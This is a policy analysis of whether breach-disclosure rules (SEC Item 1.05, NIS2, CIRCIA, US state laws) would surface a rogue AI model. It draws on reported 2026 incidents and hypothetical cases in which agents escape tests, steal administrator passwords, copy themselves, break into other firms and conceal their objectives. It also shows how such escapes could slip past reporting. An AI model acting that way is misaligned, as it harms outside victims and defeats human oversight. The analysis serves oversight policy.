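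### Do disclosure laws change behaviour?

The best evidence comes from American laws that require companies to tell people when a breach has exposed their personal data. States adopted these laws at different times between 2003 and 2018, so researchers can compare states that had a law with those that did not yet. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, found that the laws cut identity theft from breaches by an average of 6.1% between 2002 and 2009.

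Romanosky and colleagues measured identity theft because the number of known breaches is misleading. As they explained in an earlier draft, a new disclosure law forces companies to reveal breaches they would previously have kept quiet. The number can therefore rise even while companies become more secure.

The improvement may not have lasted. Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no fall in the number or size of breaches from 2005 to 2019. They found less identity theft in the years up to 2010, but no such effect over the whole period. More reporting could hide a real improvement in their breach counts, which is the problem Romanosky and colleagues describe, but it doesn't as easily explain why the effect on identity theft faded. Differences between states are also harder to detect because a national retailer with Californian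 customers had to obey California's law before its own state had one.

The details of a law seem to matter more than whether a state has one. Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, compared each state that adopted a provision with a weighted combination of other states where identity theft reports had previously followed a similar trend. Requiring companies to notify a state regulator reduced these reports by about 10%, compared with only about 3 to 5% for a basic duty to tell customers. This is encouraging for laws that would require companies to report early signs of a rogue model to an authority, although regulators are more familiar with handling stolen personal data.

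Kesari also found that reports of identity theft rose by about 5% where companies had to disclose breaches they considered low-risk. Bisogni and colleagues found that exempting such breaches keeps many of them from becoming public, so lawmakers may face a choice between missing incidents and sending too many warnings. Kesari's measure counts complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, so the rise may only reflect that people who receive a warning are more likely to complain. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about sending every ambiguous alert to the public. An authority with staff to review alerts could handle more false alarms than customers can.

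Customers may not punish careless companies in the way supporters of these laws expect. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, studied the American home improvement chain Home Depot after thieves stole the details of 56 million payment cards in 2014. They compared 188 stores within three miles of a Lowe's, the chain's main rival, with 114 stores farther away, because they expected angry customers to leave only where they had an alternative nearby. They found no sign of lost sales, but their sales estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of around 16%. The number of visits is better evidence, and makes a fall of more than about 5% unlikely.

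If customers rarely leave after a breach, companies have less to fear from disclosure than they may think. That gives them less reason to hide a breach, but also less reason to prevent one. An AI developer's business customers might react more strongly than retail customers, because they give the developer's agents access to their own systems.

Disclosure laws can also encourage managers to withhold other bad news. Obaydin, Xu and Zurbruegg (2024), in *The unintended cost of data breach notification laws*, found that these laws increased the risk of a sudden crash in a company's share price. They infer that managers held back other bad news to avoid an overreaction to the breaches they had to disclose, and that this news later came out all at once. The effect was stronger where managers had more incentive or ability to withhold news. Crashes are only indirect evidence that managers did so.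 Ashraf and Sunder (2023), in *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?*, argue that the laws reduce the risk to shareholders by encouraging managers to improve security. Both papers could be right if companies suffered fewer breaches but shareholders got less warning of other trouble.

The laws may also have changed how insiders trade their own shares. *Mandatory Data Breach Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2021) reports that insiders sold faster and at a larger profit after the laws took effect, though less so in states with stricter laws.

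### Where a rogue model doesn't fit the theory

In the disclosure models, investors put pressure on a silent company because they care what it is worth. But most of the harm from a rogue AI model may fall on people who have no stake in the company. In Case C, small shops bear the losses, and the developer's investors lose nothing unless somebody traces the copy back to the developer. Suppose an early sign means a 1% chance of $10 billion in harm to outsiders, which a prompt warning would prevent. The warning is worth $100 million to them and costs the developer $50 million. Society would gain from the warning, but a developer that counts only its own costs would not give it.

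Fines can only partly correct this. A company can't pay more than it has, so if the harm would bankrupt it anyway, a further fine for having kept quiet adds no deterrent. It is therefore important to penalise failure to report the early sign, while the company is still solvent and before the harm happens.

The disclosure models also assume that a company either tells the truth or says nothing. Smith notes that auditors or the threat of lawsuits may keep the company's statements truthful. The assumption works well for a sales figure but less well for an early sign of a rogue model, because a developer can report "a configuration error" without warning anyone. A reporting duty therefore has to require the underlying facts, such as what the agents did and which logs the staff checked, as well as the company's explanation.

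Unravelling also requires outsiders to have some idea of what a company might be hiding. Investors might eventually learn to ask a large AI developer whether any of its agents have escaped. They have little reason to ask the booking company in Case B, so they can't infer anything from its silence.

Laube and Böhme find that mandatory reporting does the most good when a break-in at one company easily puts others at risk. This strengthens the case for a duty to report rogue models, because an agent that reuses stolen passwords or copies itself clearly poses that risk. The benefit depends on an authority that can turn a report into a useful warning, and Laube and Böhme say there is no empirical evidence that authorities can do this well. It also depends on speed. Audits can make concealment riskier for a company, but a yearly audit might find an escaped copy months too late to contain it.

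## Would the SEC's four-day rule bring a rogue model to light?

Companies with shares traded in the United States must tell investors about a serious hack within four business days of deciding that it is serious. The SEC adopted this rule in July 2023, and companies began to comply that December. They report the hack under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for announcing important events between regular reports. Anyone can read the form online, so a filing could also warn other victims. But the SEC designed the rule to help investors value shares, and a rogue model can be dangerous long before it affects a share price.

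### Which AI developers have to file

The rule applies to companies that must file regular reports with the SEC, mostly those with listed shares. Many foreign companies listed in New York only have to give the SEC what they already disclose abroad, to a stock exchange or to their shareholders (SEC, 2023).

OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face had no listed shares in the summer of 2026, so the rule did not apply to them when the agents escaped. It does cover Google and Meta, which have been part of listed companies for years, and the AI developer xAI, whose owner, SpaceX, went public in June. It now also covers Anthropic, which began marketing its shares to investors on November 10 (Anthropic, 2026). The shares started trading on November 19, after a sale that raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026).

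The main exception is OpenAI, the developer with the worst known incidents. ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reports that the company filed in June, and in September Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* still had only a guess at how its lawyers would describe the dangers of AI to investors. A private company may not deceive the people who buy its shares, but it has no duty to file an 8-K.

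A company that wants to list its shares must first publish a prospectus describing the main risks to its business. Anthropic's became public on October 26 and includes more than 90 pages of risks. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors four of its models had entered real outside systems during hacking tests. One had used a password it found to gain administrator access, changed system settings and read an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their tasks or tried to evade oversight.

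In the prospectus, Anthropic also warns that misaligned behaviour in internal use could lead to models "operating outside of our intended controls" (quoted in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It adds that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure their alignment may decline.

Mills calls the prospectus unusually candid. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic is "downplaying the danger quite a lot", mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating misalignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. Mills has the better case on past incidents, because Anthropic presented the break-ins as facts, whereas Unisys had described break-ins to its investors as a hypothetical risk. But Anthropic had already announced these cases over the summer, so the prospectus didn't bring any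 of them to light. Its general warnings are less informative, because a company has a legal reason to list every danger it can think of, and a reader of ninety pages can't tell which ones its engineers have already seen.

American securities law does not impose a general duty to reveal bad news. A listed developer must disclose what specific rules such as Item 1.05 require, and it may not leave out facts if the omission would make its other statements misleading. The SEC relied on the second duty for its October 2024 penalties. In each annual report, the developer must also state whether cybersecurity threats, including past incidents, have materially affected it or are reasonably likely to.

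### When an escaped agent counts as an incident

Under eCFR's *§ 229.106 (Item 106) Cybersecurity*, a cybersecurity incident must be an unauthorised occurrence, or a series of related ones, "on or conducted through a registrant's information systems". (A registrant is a company that files with the SEC.) It must also put at risk the secrecy, accuracy or availability of "a registrant's information systems" or the data they hold. Systems the company rents count as well as those it owns.

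This definition doesn't require a human attacker or a hostile motive. If a developer's own agent takes an administrator's password and uses it to start more agents, the developer has an incident.

It is less clear that the developer has an incident when its agent attacks someone else. An attack launched from the developer's machines is "conducted through" its systems, which satisfies the first part. The second part concerns harm to "a registrant's" systems, which most naturally means the same company's. A lawyer could argue that the phrase covers any listed company, including a listed victim. But the SEC describes the duty as disclosing incidents that companies "experience", so this argument is weak.

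This gap would have mattered little for OpenAI, because its agents took over the company's own software store as they broke out. But Claude did not have to break out of anything, and there is no sign that Anthropic's own systems were ever at risk. If Anthropic had already been publicly traded in July, it could therefore have argued that Item 1.05 did not cover three break-ins by its own model.

Companies must also count related small events together. The SEC had proposed a separate requirement to disclose minor incidents that become important in combination, but it dropped that and added the words "series of related unauthorized occurrences" to the definition. JD Supra's *SEC Adopts Rules on Cybersecurity Risk* explains that a series of related intrusions can require a filing even if each one is too small to matter. The more than 80 losses of control that California says OpenAI has admitted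 might well be such a series, if all of them came from agents seeking the same kind of shortcut. But a developer would add them up only if someone had recorded them in one place and noticed the resemblance. Each company also counts only its own events, so small intrusions spread across many companies would not require a filing if each is too small on its own.

### Who decides that it is serious

The legal test of seriousness is materiality, which means a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think the information important. The SEC refused to set a dollar threshold. It told companies to consider harm to their reputation, customer relationships and competitiveness, and the likelihood of lawsuits and official investigations. This strengthens the case for disclosing an escape, because OpenAI's experience suggests that one may bring subpoenas from several states. A company can't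 properly treat an incident as immaterial on the grounds that nobody will find out, since the test concerns what investors would want to know.

An uncertain danger can be material too. In *Basic v. Levinson*, one of the Supreme Court cases behind the SEC's test, the court weighed an event's probability against its magnitude. Suppose a developer worth $40 billion sees a 2% chance that someone has stolen its model's weights, and a theft would halve its value. The expected loss is 0.02 × $20 billion = $400 million, or 1% of the company, and many investors would want to know. If the developer puts the chance at 0.1%, the expected loss is only $20 million. The developer makes this estimate itself, and early evidence is usually too thin to show which figure is right.

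The test also becomes harder to meet as developers grow. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, so an incident that cost it $50 million would equal about 0.3% of that quarter's revenue. Harm to outsiders counts only to the extent that it is likely to affect the company, for example through lawsuits.

The four business days start when the company decides the incident is material. The company must make that decision "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident, but the SEC sets no fixed number of days. It first proposed "as soon as reasonably practicable", but softened the wording after companies complained that they would have to decide before they had enough information.

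The SEC gave examples of unreasonable delay. A company may not postpone the meeting of the board committee that decides whether an incident is material, or extend its internal deadlines for assessing an incident's severity. It also may not wait for complete information if it already knows enough to decide, as it might when an intruder has reached its "crown jewels" or taken large quantities of particularly important data.

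If OpenAI had been a listed company in July 2026, the rule would probably have changed little. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on Monday, July 20, and told the public the next day. If it had judged the matter material that Monday, its filing would not have been due until Friday, July 24. The responders to the July 5 takeover thought they were dealing with a software fault, so they would have had no reason to consult the company's securities lawyers. The rule might have helped only if OpenAI had routinely referred every administrator-level takeover to those lawyers.

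Outsiders can't easily check whether a company delayed. The SEC's original proposal required a company to state when it discovered the incident, but the final rule requires only the material aspects of the incident's "timing". The omission matters because Lin and She found signs that hacked companies misstate their discovery dates.

A company also risks more from a false filing than from a late one. Investors can't sue it for securities fraud merely because it failed to file under Item 1.05, and filing late doesn't take away its right to sell new shares by the quickest route. But if it files something materially wrong, investors may be able to sue. The SEC can still punish a company for not filing, but this difference in risk gives a cautious lawyer one more reason to wait.

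### What a filing has to contain

A company must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its material impact or likely impact on the company. It need not give technical details of its systems or planned response if disclosing them would hinder the response. If it does not yet have some of the required information, it must say so and add the information in an amendment. The amendment is due within four business days after the company determines the missing information or it becomes available (rule instructions, reprinted in Holland & Knight, 2023).

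Item 1.05 does not specifically require a company to state that the intruder was an AI system. A company that knew this might have to disclose it as part of the incident's "nature". The SEC faulted Avaya for leaving out its intruder's likely link to a government, which supports that view. But a company that wrote "an unauthorised third party gained access to certain systems" would usually have complied, and it would not have to investigate further to identify the third party.

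The US Attorney General can also delay a filing by telling the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay can last up to 30 days. The Attorney General can extend it by another 30 and, in extraordinary cases and only on national security grounds, by a final 60. After 120 days, the SEC would have to grant any further delay. An escaped model might well qualify, particularly while the authorities were searching for copies of it. The government would then at least know about the escape, but other companies might go four months without a reason to search their systems.

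### Few filings, and fewer that matter

Companies rarely file under Item 1.05. An unsigned website that does not explain its method counts about 60 filings from December 2023 to mid-2026 (databreachcost.pages.dev, 2026), or roughly two a month from several thousand listed companies. The number may be low partly because most break-ins are immaterial, although the SEC said when it adopted the rule that companies seemed to be underreporting.

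In the first months, companies also filed under Item 1.05 about incidents they had not found to be material. In May 2024 Erik Gerding, then the head of the SEC division that reviews company filings, asked them to stop and suggested they use Item 8.01, the heading for voluntary announcements, instead. Paul, Weiss' *SEC Staff Clarifies Form 8-K Reporting Requirements for Cyber Incidents* explains that Gerding feared the Item 1.05 filings would confuse investors. A company that files under Item 8.01 before deciding whether an incident is material must still decide without unreasonable delay (Gerding, 2024).

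Most companies took the suggestion. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) found that 41 companies had disclosed a new incident since April 2024, 26 (63%) under Item 8.01 and 15 under Item 1.05. When companies later amended their filings, they mainly confirmed that operations had resumed and that the incident had no material impact. The amendments often left unclear when the company had learned the new information, so readers could not tell whether the company had added it within the four-day deadline.

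An early sign of a rogue model would fit better under Item 8.01, because a company can file under that item while it is still unsure. But filing under Item 8.01 is voluntary, and the companies with the strongest reasons to stay quiet are the least likely to do it.

The SEC has also retreated in court. In October 2023 it sued SolarWinds and Timothy Brown, the company's chief information security officer, for misleading investors about its security before and after the attack on its Orion software. Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case in July 2024, including every claim about what SolarWinds told investors after it discovered the attack. He found that those claims relied on hindsight and speculation. In November 2025 the SEC dropped the remaining claims, which concerned an earlier security statement on the company's website, and it cannot bring them again.

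The SolarWinds filings dated from 2020, so the case did not test Item 1.05. The case could make companies either more or less candid, because it reduces the fear that the SEC will later challenge their wording, both for those that file early, in good faith and with incomplete information, and for those that describe a break-in too mildly.

Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, wants companies to disclose less. In January 2026, he announced a full review of Regulation S-K, which defines a cybersecurity incident (*SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*). A month later, he called for "the minimum effective dose of regulation", grounded in financial materiality, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Chairman Atkins Offers Details on Planned Disclosure Rule Reforms* (2026). If the SEC applied that principle to Item 1.05, reputational harm and the threat of an investigation might count for less.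 Those are the most likely reasons that an escape without large financial costs would be material.

The SEC appears not to have changed the definition by early December 2026. The eCFR's June update still had the 2023 wording, and the SEC's 2026 proposals dealt with other subjects. In November the SEC (2026) proposed changes to the disclosure of executive pay. Orrick's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Semiannual Reporting by Reporting Companies* (2026) describes a May proposal to let companies report twice a year instead of every quarter. That change would indirectly make Item 1.05 more important, because a company that chose it could go six months between regular reports.

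### Does filing early do harm?

When the SEC proposed the rule, many companies and trade groups objected that a public filing would help attackers. They said it could tip off an intruder who was still inside, or draw other attackers to the same weakness, perhaps at other companies that used the same supplier. Some feared that companies would stop warning one another, in case a shared warning later became evidence that they had known an incident was serious.

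The SEC responded by reducing what a company has to disclose. The final rule does not require a company to state whether the incident is ongoing, whether it has fixed the problem, or whether anyone took data. The SEC accepted that a filing alone might still alert an intruder, but judged that investors' need for the information justified the risk. It also assured companies that they could warn others immediately, because sharing a warning does not in itself mean they have decided that the incident is material.

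That reply works fairly well for a rogue model. An agent with web access could read a filing and might then move or copy itself, but if the agents still run on the developer's own machines, the developer can shut them down before filing. The danger is greater when a copy is running elsewhere, and the Attorney General's power to delay disclosure would be most useful then. But the details the SEC removed to avoid helping attackers, such as whether the intruder is still active, are much of what another victim would need to know.

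The other common objection was that early filings would mislead investors with tentative or wrong information, including reports of incidents that look serious at first but turn out not to be. The SEC replied that a company has usually gathered much information by the time it decides whether an incident is material. It also argued that waiting longer would keep shares mispriced and let insiders profit in the meantime.

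Experience partly supports the objectors. Within six months, Gerding had to discourage filings under the rule for incidents whose materiality was still undecided, and later amendments mostly reported no material impact. Early signs of a rogue model would produce many more false alarms than ordinary break-ins do. That is a good argument against making companies announce every such sign to the stock market, but a much weaker one against confidential reports to an authority.

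### The three cases

The rule would almost certainly not bring Case A to light. The case counts as an incident under the definition, because the developer's agents used an administrator's password without permission. But the agents cost the developer $60,000, which is 0.003% of its yearly revenue, no data left the network, and no customer noticed. A lawyer with California's suit against OpenAI in mind could argue that investors would want to know that unauthorised agents had run unseen for eleven days. The company would more probably decide that the incident was immaterial, and no outsider would have the evidence to disagree.

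Case B involves two listed companies. The booking company clearly has an incident, but a $300,000 clean-up and forty minutes of slow pages are unlikely to be material unless its clinics start to leave. It might file voluntarily under Item 8.01, but the filing would describe an unknown intruder. The rule requires nothing of the developer until it reads its own record of the agents' connections. If it does, it may well have to file, because its agents had also escaped their test environment, and a break-in at another company could lead to lawsuits and lost customers. So the rule could make the developer confirm Case B after discovering it, but would do little to speed up the discovery.

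The rule comes closest to working in Case C. A model's weights are among the most valuable things a developer owns, and their theft closely matches the SEC's example of an intruder who reaches the "crown jewels". A developer that recognised the theft would almost certainly have to file within days, even if it didn't know where the weights had gone. But its staff mistook the transfer for a backup, so the company has not discovered an incident and has nothing to assess. No one else would report it either. Most of the 2,000 shops are too small to be listed, and the cloud companies see the copy as a customer using a stolen card, which endangers none of their systems. Even if the payment company added up the $600,000 in refund claims, it could find the total too small, and too much like ordinary fraud, to report.

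## Would NIS2 or CIRCIA reports warn the authorities?

Two other laws, both from 2022, require companies to report incidents to a government cybersecurity authority instead of the stock market. NIS2 is a European Union directive on the security of important services, and the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) is an American law. Authorities generally keep these reports confidential, so a company that files one has less to fear from customers, investors and the press. It also has less reason to wait until it is certain, because few people would learn of a mistaken report.

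Neither law has had its full effect yet. An EU directive binds a country's companies only once that country has passed its own law to carry it out. The deadline for passing those laws for NIS2 was October 17, 2024. In May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 of the 27 member states that they had not finished, and Germany's law took effect only that December.

CIRCIA's reporting duties begin when the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) puts a final rule into effect. CISA published its proposed rule, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements*, in April 2024. It then missed a legal deadline in October 2025 and a target of May 2026 (Poireault, *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for Sweeping New Cyber Reporting Rules*, 2026). The final rule went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026. It was still listed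 as pending on November 10 (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026) and appears not to have come out by early December. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

According to the law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026), the draft final rule is not public, so the 2024 proposal is the best available guide. It is probably a fair one, because three lawyers who reviewed CISA's June public meetings on the rule expect no substantial change in the requirements (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, 2026).

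### Which organisations have to report

NIS2 covers 18 sectors, including energy, health and digital infrastructure. According to an unsigned compliance guide, *NIS2 Directive*, the law applies to companies in those sectors with at least 50 employees or €10 million in yearly turnover, and to a few kinds of internet business of any size. AI development is not one of the sectors, but cloud computing is, and the directive defines it broadly as on-demand remote access to a shared pool of computing resources. A developer that sells access to its models over the internet probably qualifies. Foreign cloud companies that serve European customers are covered even if they have no office in Europe, and they must appoint a representative there.

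CIRCIA would apply to organisations in 16 "critical infrastructure" sectors, including information technology. An organisation in one of these sectors would have to report if it is too large to count as a small business, or if it meets any of several criteria that apply regardless of size. One criterion is knowingly supplying software or IT services to the federal government. Frank Balonis, a security executive whom Poireault interviewed, puts the total at about 316,000 organisations.

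The developer in Cases A, B and C, with $2 billion in revenue, would very probably meet the size test. But many participants in the June meetings asked CISA to drop that test. If CISA did, a large AI developer might be covered only if it sold to the government or made software with privileged access to other systems. Most leading developers would probably still be covered, but for reasons unrelated to the danger of their models.

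Hugging Face hosts models and rents out computing power, so it would probably fall under both NIS2 and CIRCIA. The laws wouldn't cover a volunteer wiki such as DseWiki, where OpenAI's agents left thousands of posts, or the chemistry teacher's site, and they probably wouldn't cover many of the other small sites the agents used. Some of the most visible evidence of 2026 therefore appeared on sites whose owners would have had no duty to report it.

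### What counts as significant under NIS2

Article 23 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), known as NIS2, requires companies to notify a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), or another authority their country has chosen, of any incident with a significant impact on their services. According to the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the text, *Cybersecurity risk-management measures and reporting obligations*, an incident is significant if it "has caused or is capable of causing" severe disruption of the company's services or financial loss, or if it has caused or could cause considerable damage to others.

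NIS2 is better suited to early signs than the SEC's rule, because the words "capable of causing" mean a company can't dismiss an incident merely for doing little damage. The deadlines are also short. The company must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, and a fuller notice within 72 hours with a first assessment of the severity and any technical traces of the intruder. A final report on the cause follows a month later.

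The Commission's Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 replaces the general test with more exact ones for cloud companies and some other digital businesses. An incident at these businesses is significant if it causes, or could cause, a direct loss of more than €500,000 or 5% of yearly turnover, whichever is lower. It is also significant if it could leak trade secrets, if it kills someone or seriously harms their health, or if a suspected malicious intruder gains access that could severely disrupt operations. Further thresholds depend on the type of business.

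| Event | Cloud provider | Online marketplace, search engine or social network |
|---|---|---|
| Complete outage | Longer than 30 minutes | Any length, if it affects more than 5% of EU users or 1 million |
| Reduced service | Longer than an hour, for more than 5% of EU users or 1 million | Any length, for more than 5% of EU users or 1 million |
| Data compromised by a suspected malicious act | Any number of users | Any number of users |
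| Data compromised in another way | More than 5% of EU users or 1 million | More than 5% of EU users or 1 million |

Where the table gives a percentage and a number, the smaller of the two applies.

Whether a firm must report a data theft can depend on what "malicious" means. A victim firm that finds an unknown intruder will naturally suspect malice, so it would have to report almost any theft of its data. A developer that finds its own agent responsible can argue that nobody meant any harm. It would then have to report a data leak only if it affected many users or met one of the general tests. An intrusion could therefore stop being reportable once the developer recognises its own model as the source.

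The regulation also counts two or more small incidents within six months as one significant incident if they have the same apparent cause and together exceed the limit for financial loss. An AI developer's models might escape from tests dozens of times for the same reason without the losses ever reaching that limit, because each escape costs little more than computing time.

According to the regulation's introduction, a company is "aware" once a first assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty that a significant incident has occurred. It should make that assessment promptly. But an engineer who dismisses an alert as a false alarm never reaches that certainty, so the 24 hours never begin. NIS2 also lets companies report near misses voluntarily, but, as with voluntary filings to the SEC, those with a reason to stay quiet are the least likely to report.

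### What would count under CIRCIA

CISA's proposal has a higher bar. A company would have to report a "substantial cyber incident", which must lead to at least one of four results:

- a substantial loss of the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems
- a serious impact on the safety and resilience of its operations
- a disruption of its ability to do business or deliver goods and services
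- unauthorised access that came through a compromised cloud or hosting provider, or through the company's supply chain

CISA explains that Congress limited CIRCIA to incidents that actually jeopardise a system, excluding those that only threaten to. Failed break-ins, blocked phishing emails and scans with no sign of entry would usually not count. OpenAI's alert of June 27, 2026, about a scan of machines inside its own network, resembles the last example. If staff had not investigated beyond the scan, they would have had nothing to report under the law.

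The proposal deals better with uncertainty about the cause. A company would have to report within 72 hours of when it "reasonably believes" that a reportable incident has occurred, or within 24 hours of paying a ransom. If it has suffered one of the four results and reasonably believes that someone acted without lawful authority, it would have to report even if it hasn't confirmed the cause or identified who was responsible. CISA argues that waiting for confirmation would defeat the purpose of the law, which is partly to warn other organisations before they become victims.

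By contrast, a company that knows the cause for certain has to report only if the activity lacked lawful authority. A developer might argue that its agents were running a test it had ordered, on machines it owned. The proposal also excludes good-faith actions taken at the specific request of a system's owner, an exception meant for authorised security testing. The argument is weak if the agents stole an administrator's password, since nobody requested that. But a developer could still use it to justify not reporting, and CISA would not hear it unless it already knew about the incident.

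### What the reports would reveal about the intruder

Article 23 of NIS2 does not specifically require a company to name the intruder or say whether it was an AI. The early warning covers only whether the company suspects an unlawful or malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. According to the unsigned compliance guide *NIS2*, a company gives its first technical traces at 72 hours and the root cause in the final report. A suspicion about an AI agent would fit best under the root cause. The final report comes a month after the 72-hour notice, but a company may mention the suspicion earlier.

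CIRCIA reports would have more room to report a suspected AI agent. The company would have to provide any identifying information it has, including contact details, about "each actor" it reasonably believes responsible. CISA evidently had people in mind, but an account of an AI agent and its developer would fit. The company would also have to describe the intruder's methods, the weaknesses exploited and any malicious software, and give the dates the incident began and was detected. The SEC had dropped the detection date from its own rule.

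These requirements apply only to information the company has. A victim that never investigated who was behind the attack could leave the section on actors nearly empty and still comply. If it later learned something substantial, it would have to send an update, unless it had already notified CISA that the incident was over and fully resolved. In Case B, the booking company could send that notice after changing its passwords. It might then have no duty to update its report when the developer called a month later and admitted that its agents were responsible.

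CISA already has a voluntary reporting form, which it revised on November 9. Mascellino reports that it covers malware, social engineering, hacking techniques and insider threats, and does not mention any category for AI. An agent loose inside its developer's network would fit awkwardly under "insider threat". But the form uses the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking methods, to describe an intruder's behaviour, so two victims could describe the same agent in matching terms even if both believed they were dealing with criminals.

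### What a company risks by reporting, or by staying silent

CISA's proposal would strongly protect companies from the legal risks that encourage silence. Nobody could sue a company for submitting a report, or use the report as evidence in court. The same protection would cover drafts and other documents created only to prepare the report, so a demand such as Alabama's, for every draft of OpenAI's public account, could not reach them. Members of the public could not obtain the report under freedom of information laws. With narrow exceptions, federal and state authorities could not use information learned solely from the report to regulate the company.

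The protection does not cover the incident itself. A victim could still sue, and a court could still order the company to hand over its ordinary logs and messages. The government could also use a report to investigate or prosecute related crimes, including computer fraud, although it could not show the report in court. This is little problem for a victim firm, which wants the intruder caught, but if a developer's agents broke into someone else's systems, the investigation might be into the developer. CISA designed these protections mainly for victims, so they are weakest for a developer in that position, which has the most to reveal.

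Under NIS2, a report does not in itself increase a company's liability, but the directive has no equally detailed bar on using reports in court. The authorities may also inform the public, or order the company to do so, when that is necessary to prevent or deal with an incident. In return for the report, Article 23, in the copy published by Springlex (2022), requires the authority to give the company initial feedback and, if the company asks, advice on limiting the damage, within 24 hours where possible.

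Confidentiality also lowers the penalty needed to deter silence. In the earlier example, reporting cost a company $50 million and the chance of discovery was 30%, so being caught had to cost about $167 million. If a confidential report cost only $10 million, mostly in legal fees and the risk of a leak, a penalty of about $33 million would be enough. NIS2 requires countries to set the maximum fine for large companies in the most critical sectors, including cloud computing, at no less than €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with $2 billion in revenue, 2% is $40 million, so the maximum fine alone would be enough. It would be too small if the chance of discovery fell below 25%, and in Case A the chance is far lower.

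CISA could not impose a comparable fine for failing to report. If it suspected that a company had hidden an incident, it could ask for information and, if the answer was missing or inadequate, issue a subpoena. A court could punish a company that ignored the subpoena, and federal contractors might also lose the right to compete for government work. Information given under subpoena would lack the protections given to reports. A company that CISA already suspects therefore has good reason to cooperate early, but one that nobody suspects has much less reason to come forward.

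Under CISA's proposal, once a company reasonably believed that a reportable incident had happened, it would also have to keep the relevant logs, traces and investigators' reports for at least two years after its last required report. This would prevent the company from deleting logs on a thirty-day schedule during an inquiry. But it would not require investigators to write a report, so a lawyer could still tell them to put nothing in writing.

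### The law that protects shared warnings

Companies can also warn one another directly. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets them share technical details of a threat, such as an attacker's network address, with the government or other companies, including competitors, and protects them from lawsuits over doing so. JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data…* points out that the Act doesn't require anyone to report anything, a gap that CIRCIA was partly meant to fill.

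This protection has become unreliable. The Act expired on October 1, 2025, and Congress revived it on November 12, at first only until the end of January 2026. It has lapsed twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). In September, DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) reported that the latest temporary extension runs to December 11, 2026.

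In early November, three dozen business groups pressed Congress to renew the Act, citing the threat from AI (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). They wanted a ten-year renewal in the annual defense bill (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Renewal has stalled in the Senate, where Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, will accept a long-term renewal only if it includes a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*).

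Industry groups and federal officials have warned that a lapse in CISA 2015 could discourage companies from sharing information about breaches and threats, according to *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December* (The IT Nerd, 2026). The industry groups have an interest in the outcome, but the warning is plausible because lawyers who already withhold written findings from the authorities are unlikely to start sharing them in return for legal protection that may expire in a week.

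The Act matters because companies can sometimes warn each other faster than a government can warn them. If Hugging Face had found the address of a machine the agents were using, other companies could have blocked it the same day. But the Act protects a company from liability for sharing information, not for the conduct the information reveals, so a developer that warned other companies about its own escaped agents could still be sued over the escape.

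### Could one agency connect the reports?

An agency can recognise a pattern only if at least two victims report. Suppose a rogue model breaks into n companies and each reports with probability r, independently of the others. The chance that the agency receives two or more reports is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ − n·r·(1 − r)ⁿ⁻¹

With five victims, the chance that at least two report is 8% if each has a 10% chance of reporting, 57% if each has a 35% chance, and 97% if each has a 70% chance. In the study by Meurs and colleagues, the police knew about roughly 35% of ransomware attacks on large Dutch companies, all of them before NIS2. Compliance with the directive is hard to measure because an authority's files contain only the incidents that companies reported. A legal duty should raise the share of incidents reported, but companies can't report an agent they never noticed.

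In the United States, one agency, CISA, would receive the reports, which is a great advantage. CISA expects better data from its new form to help it connect incidents that would otherwise look separate. To recognise a rogue model, CISA would need someone to compare addresses and methods across reports and then ask who owned the machines. This approach can work, since Hugging Face's evidence included the network name of OpenAI's software store.

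In Europe, five victims in five countries might report to five different authorities, so no authority would have two reports to compare. An authority must inform other affected countries about a cross-border incident, but it may not learn that an incident is cross-border, because a company that sees only its own intruder may not know about other victims. National authorities also send a summary to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, every three months. These summaries are anonymous and combine many incidents, so they can show a trend but are poorly suited to matching two victims of the same agent.

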